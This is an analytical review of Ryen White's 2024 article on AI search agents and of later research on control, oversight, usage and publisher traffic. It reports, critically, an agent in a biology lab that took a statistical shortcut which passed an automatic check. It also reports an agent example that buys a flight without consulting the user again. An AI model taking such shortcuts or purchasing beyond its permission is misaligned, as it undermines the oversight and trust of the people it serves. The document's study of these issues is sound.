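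The copilot may have taken up time that people would otherwise have spent reading. Nearly everyone in that group tried it before searching, and their conversations lasted about three minutes on average. Across all three groups, people who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none, although more careful people may have opened more results. Many participants wanted an answer and resented the coaching. One told the copilot, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". It is therefore important that an agent first detect whether someone wants to learn, as White requires.

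The trial tested one answer per person, not what people remembered or how they searched later, so the coaching may have had benefits it couldn't detect. The trial also shows that reading search results doesn't guarantee a right answer. The correct answer was "no" for two of the three treatments, but snippets that supported only "yes" were about twice as common as those that supported only "no". Of the first clicks on either kind, 97% were on a "yes" snippet.

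### Human control

White thinks searchers both lose and gain control when they use an agent. They leave writing the answer entirely to the agent and have less say over the queries, but they can describe their task in much more detail. White writes that people want to know what information an answer includes or leaves out, and why. Besides his rule about permission, he proposes letting them adjust how specific or diverse the answers are. He also calls for user studies on the effects of each gain and loss of control.

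He also writes that control and automation are "not a zero-sum game", citing *Human-Centered AI* (2022) by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Engineers have often placed automation on a single scale, where a person controls less as the machine does more. Shneiderman treats control and automation as separate scales. An airbag is highly automated and gives its user almost no control, and a bicycle is the opposite. Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both, as in a digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically but lets the photographer frame the picture, see a preview and change the settings.

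The camera shows that the combination is possible, but it is harder to achieve with a search agent. A photographer can see at a glance that a picture is too dark, but someone reading an itinerary can't see the hotels the agent rejected or the outdated page it relied on. They may not realize that the agent needs correcting, even if they have every option to correct it.

Passi and Singh make a similar argument in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing AI agents in 2026. They say people can intervene effectively only if they know what an agent can do, can observe its work and have real control over it. They think developers tend to focus on ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

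Recording everything doesn't solve this. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a five-agent Microsoft system built on AutoGen, the framework White cites. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user would have had to read 7,230 words to check their work.

In the laboratory, one agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the automatic check, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Passi and Singh add that more reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent. Their evidence is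 qualitative and comes from expert users, so it doesn't show how often ordinary searchers would miss such problems.

In the second SUV experiment, a simpler case, all participants had the same formal control because they could question the tool's answer by asking again. Among those who began the problematic comparison by asking the tool to do all of it, 2 of 19 without highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 15 of 31 with highlighting. The tool did the same share of the work in both groups. This supports Shneiderman's view that designers can give people more effective control without reducing automation, at least when the system can tell which parts of its work are doubtful. Highlighting would have helped the biologists only if the agent had flagged its own shortcut.

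## How was the article received, and how have its expectations fared?

*Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents* has drawn few published responses, and a sustained critique is hard to find. The librarian Gary Price announced the article on the library news site infoDOCKET on 25 August 2024, reprinting its opening paragraph, key points and diagram of the search frontier without comment. The article's page on the magazine's website has a discussion section but shows no comments.

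Some machine-written summaries wrongly credit the article with a test in which AI agents completed 14.41% of tasks and people completed 78.24%. The figures come from *WebArena* (2023), in which Zhou, Xu and colleagues present a set of websites for testing web agents.

### Citations in later research

*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) cites the article as one of several works on agents that help people find information, for instance by writing their queries. It doesn't discuss White's argument.

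Experiments by Nachimovsky and colleagues bear on White's question of whether search engines should rank results differently for machines. The researchers built software agents that write queries, edit documents or rank results. Some agents matched words, some compared meanings as lists of numbers, and some used a large language model. Search worked less well when the agent writing the query and the agent ranking the results were of different types. The usefulness of an agent's search results may therefore depend on how well its queries suit the search engine, as well as on the order of the results.

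Other researchers reached similar ideas without citing the article. In *Agentic Information Retrieval*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2024) also use travel planning as an example, and they define the goal mathematically. They describe a search as a series of states. A state includes what the traveler knows and wants, along with facts such as whether the hotel is booked. Each action by the agent can change the state. The agent should act to maximize E[*r*(*g*, *τ*)], where *g* is the state the traveler wants to reach, *τ* is the whole sequence of states and actions, *r* measures how well the sequence met the goal, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Ordinary search is the special case in which the system can only pick items from a fixed collection.

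White had asked for measures of success on the whole task, and *r* is one, although somebody still has to decide how to calculate it. The overlap suggests that several groups were pursuing similar ideas in 2024, so the article's influence is hard to judge.

### An earlier case against answer engines

In *Situating Search* (2022), Chirag Shah and Emily Bender had already argued against search systems that answer questions directly. They were responding to a Google research paper that imagined search engines acting like human experts, and to two Google language systems, LaMDA and MUM. Shah later organized the Redmond workshop with White, and Bender is a linguist at Shah's university.

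Their technical objection is that language models learn to predict words and have no access to what the words mean. A model can produce a plausible but false answer and attach a link that doesn't support it. They also object that people often search to learn what the options are, and that a single answer hides them, even if the model makes no mistakes. Someone facing eviction might ask who can help, and the relevant pages might come from government offices, charities and predatory companies. With a list of results, the searcher can see this range and start to tell the sources apart.

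Shah and Bender also worry that a direct answer sounds final and leaves the question's assumptions unchallenged. In 2021, for example, Google named Kannada, which about 40 million people speak, when asked for the ugliest language in India.

White's article addresses some of these objections. The systems he describes retrieve pages before answering and link to those pages, and he wants lists of results to remain available. He also shares the concern about learning. Shah and Bender draw on his earlier research on exploratory search to make their case.

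Part of their case is now out of date. They thought it would take "science-fiction level advances" for a dialogue agent to replace a human information specialist. Their example was a person looking for a nurse's telephone line who doesn't know that the right number depends on their insurance. Chat agents can now ask about the person's insurance. Better models don't remove the objection about hidden options, because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

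### How White's position developed

White's later papers give more detail on when people want an agent and what an agent needs around it. In the May 2024 preprint *Panmodal Information Interaction*, Shah and White use "panmodal" for systems that offer several ways of finding information and help people switch between them and combine them for one task. They asked a few hundred crowdworkers in the United States which tool they found most appropriate for each of six tasks, and kept 130 responses after removing bots and poor answers.

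| Task | Search | Chat | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a vacation | 61% | 28% | 6% | 5% |
| Looking up an upcoming event | 58% | 11% | 29% | 2% |
| Learning a new skill | 31% | 23% | 41% | 5% |
| Diagnosing medical symptoms | 28% | 30% | 30% | 12% |
| Explaining photosynthesis | 17% | 55% | 24% | 5% |
| Writing a work report | 15% | 60% | 20% | 5% |

In Shah and White's survey from early 2024, more people chose ordinary search for planning a vacation, White's main example of a task for agents, than for any other task. For learning a skill, chat came third, behind "both" and search, although Shah and White write that people preferred it. The survey was small, and what people preferred may differ from what would have served them best.

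Shah and White also looked at switching between search and chat. People who started with search used the two tools as complements, and were about as likely to move to chat as to continue searching. Those who started with chat were much less likely to switch. Chat seems to have been enough for many of them, and Shah and White suggest that its direct answers left less need to explore.

In *Agents Are Not Enough* (December 2024), Shah and White took a more skeptical view of agents. They define an agent as an autonomous program that acts for a user, which is narrower than White's earlier definition because it excludes chat assistants that only answer questions. They write that agents, by definition, "remove agency from a user" in exchange for saving time and effort. White's magazine article had said that control and automation aren't a zero-sum game. The two positions are compatible if a person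 can give up control of the steps and keep control of the result, but Shah and White are more open about the loss of control.

Shah and White measure an agent's value as its perceived benefit minus its perceived cost, including time and privacy. An agent that keeps interrupting people may not be worth using, and one that never asks may do the wrong thing. They propose an arrangement with three kinds of software:

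- Agents are narrow programs, each trained for a specific task.
- Sims represent the user. Each Sim draws on the person's profile, preferences and behavior to capture one side of their life.
- An Assistant knows the user well, communicates with them directly, and calls on Sims and Agents as needed.

For the Paris trip, the Assistant might pick a Sim that reflects how the traveler likes to spend vacations. The Sim would then deal with a flight-booking Agent, so the traveler wouldn't have to answer every question. But even if the Sim correctly predicts that the traveler would accept a nonrefundable ticket, the traveler hasn't given permission to buy one. Shah and White want users to supervise the creation of their Sims, but they don't specify which decisions a Sim may make alone. They report no test of the design.

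By 2025, White was concentrating on task completion, which he had covered only in a short passage of his 2024 article. In a ten-page article, Nath, White and their colleagues call it the "next frontier in information access".

### Has human use of search engines peaked?

White wrote in *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents* that agents are "a complement to, not a replacement for, traditional search engines". In 2025 he told John Delaney, "Human usage of search engines may have reached its peak." Delaney was interviewing him for *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, a news feature in Communications of the ACM that doesn't mention White's article.

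The two statements are compatible, because the first is about systems and the second is about people. If agents run more of the searches, search engines could handle more queries than ever while people visit them less. White made this point in the interview, saying that agents increasingly use search results as material for answers and actions. He added that search engines show about ten links because people can't read many more, whereas a language model could process thousands or even millions of documents without needing a ranking.

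The meaning of "complement" has shifted, however. In 2024, White expected people to move between search and chat, and some form of query and result list to remain central to finding information. In the interview, the search engine mainly serves the agent, and the person may never see the list. This makes Shah and Bender's objection more pressing, because a person who doesn't see the list can't notice the options the agent left out.

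White gave no usage figures to support the idea of a peak in searching. Some evidence suggests that software now accesses websites heavily. Toshit Panigrahi, head of TollBit, told Communications of the ACM that Google's indexing software might visit a publisher's articles 1,000 times a day, while AI applications might access the same articles tens of thousands of times. TollBit helps publishers charge for such access, so it has an interest in the comparison. Automated visits also don't show that people are searching less.

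Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) go further than White. In *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research*, they argue that language models will "fundamentally replace" traditional search for complex needs. They describe systems that plan a series of searches, read the results and revise the plan as they go. One benchmark they discuss, BrowseComp, consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Success on these questions is good evidence that an agent can search persistently, but weaker evidence that it can help plan a vacation, because people often discover what they want by looking at the options.

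### Do people bring harder tasks to agents?

White expected that the tasks people bring to agents "may well also increase in complexity" as they learn what agents can do. In *The Use of Generative Search Engines for Knowledge Work and Complex Tasks*, Suri, Counts and colleagues compared how people used Bing Copilot and ordinary Bing search, and found that people used Copilot for more knowledge work and for more cognitively complex tasks. White and Shah co-wrote the study, which concerns a product of White's employer.

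The finding supports White's view that agents attract harder tasks than search engines do, but he predicted a change over time, and testing that would require following the same kinds of users for months or years. Early Copilot users may also have differed from the average Bing user. The result fits the survey in *Panmodal Information Interaction*, where people favored chat for writing a report and search for planning a vacation. Both suggest that agents first attracted complex job tasks more than the personal planning in White's example.

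Google's search page shows a related pattern, although Google decides when an AI summary appears. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 68,879 searches from March 2025. Only 8% of searches with one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more. This resembles the automatic routing White proposed, except that a long query doesn't necessarily involve a complex task, since someone can use ten words to ask when a museum opens.

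The hardest tasks in White's table include "solve" and "invent", which he rated as highly complex for both searchers and agents. He measures complexity for agents by computation and number of requests, so a high rating means that a task takes an agent a lot of computation and many requests, though the agent may still be able to do it.

Agents can verify work more easily in some subjects than in others. Software can check a formal mathematical proof step by step, but no equivalent tool exists for travel plans.

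### Do the new products act for people?

White was right to expect that assistants would move from answers to actions. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, within a year of the article's publication. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can book reservations, the kind of simple action White wanted developers to start with, or plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. This example came from an AI company, however, and not from a traditional search engine.

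A product's ability to make a booking doesn't show how often people let it do so, or how often it books the right thing. How much control people keep also depends on the design. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a person asks for a flight to New York next weekend within a budget, and the agent compares the options and buys a ticket without consulting the person again. White's rule would allow this only if the original request counts as permission to buy. A budget limits the loss, but the traveler might still have wanted to see the departure time before paying.

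### The paradox of reuse

The paradox White warned about begins with fewer visits to websites, and there is good evidence for that step. Pew Research Center found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on links inside the summary in only about 1% of visits, which offset little of the difference. They also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

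The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. They appeared more often for questions and long queries, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway. Pew identified the summaries by repeating the March searches in April, so some people may have originally seen a different page.

Even if the summaries caused the whole difference, their effect on total traffic would have been modest at that time. About 18% of searches produced a summary, and people clicked a link in about 9% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% for pages without one. This would reduce clicks from Google by roughly 7% overall. The loss would grow as summaries spread, and would be larger for sites whose subjects attract more of them. Nick Eubanks of the marketing company Semrush told Communications of the ACM that appearances of AI Overviews in travel searches had grown by more than 3,100% since September 2024, but he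 didn't give the starting level, which may have been very low.

AI search engines sent publishers little traffic in return. They supplied 0.04% of publishers' external referrals in the first quarter of 2025, while Google's traditional search supplied 85%, according to TollBit figures also in the magazine's feature. Part of the gap reflects how many more people used Google, so the figures don't measure how often the users of each tool click. Still, they cast doubt on White's main safeguard, links to sources, because a link that nobody follows gives a website credit but no advertising income.

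The click data also weaken White's answer to Shah and Bender. Google kept its list of results below the summary, much as White recommends, but people still used the list less.

The later steps of the paradox are harder to establish. Neither Pew nor TollBit measured whether people wrote less or whether models got worse as a result. Publishers have responded in ways that could change the outcome. Some, including the Associated Press and the Financial Times, have made licensing deals with OpenAI, which pay them even if no one visits their sites. Others have sued AI companies or blocked AI crawlers from their sites. Blocking could deprive models of new material even if people keep writing as much. Licensing could keep large publishers' material available to models, but the owner of a small website about Paris museums is less likely to be offered a deal.

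The content that remains may also become less varied. Nachimovsky and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people competing for a high search ranking copied the top-ranked pages, which made the collection more uniform. Language-model agents that edited documents did the same. If publishers compete to have AI agents use their pages, the range of information could shrink even if the number of new pages holds steady.
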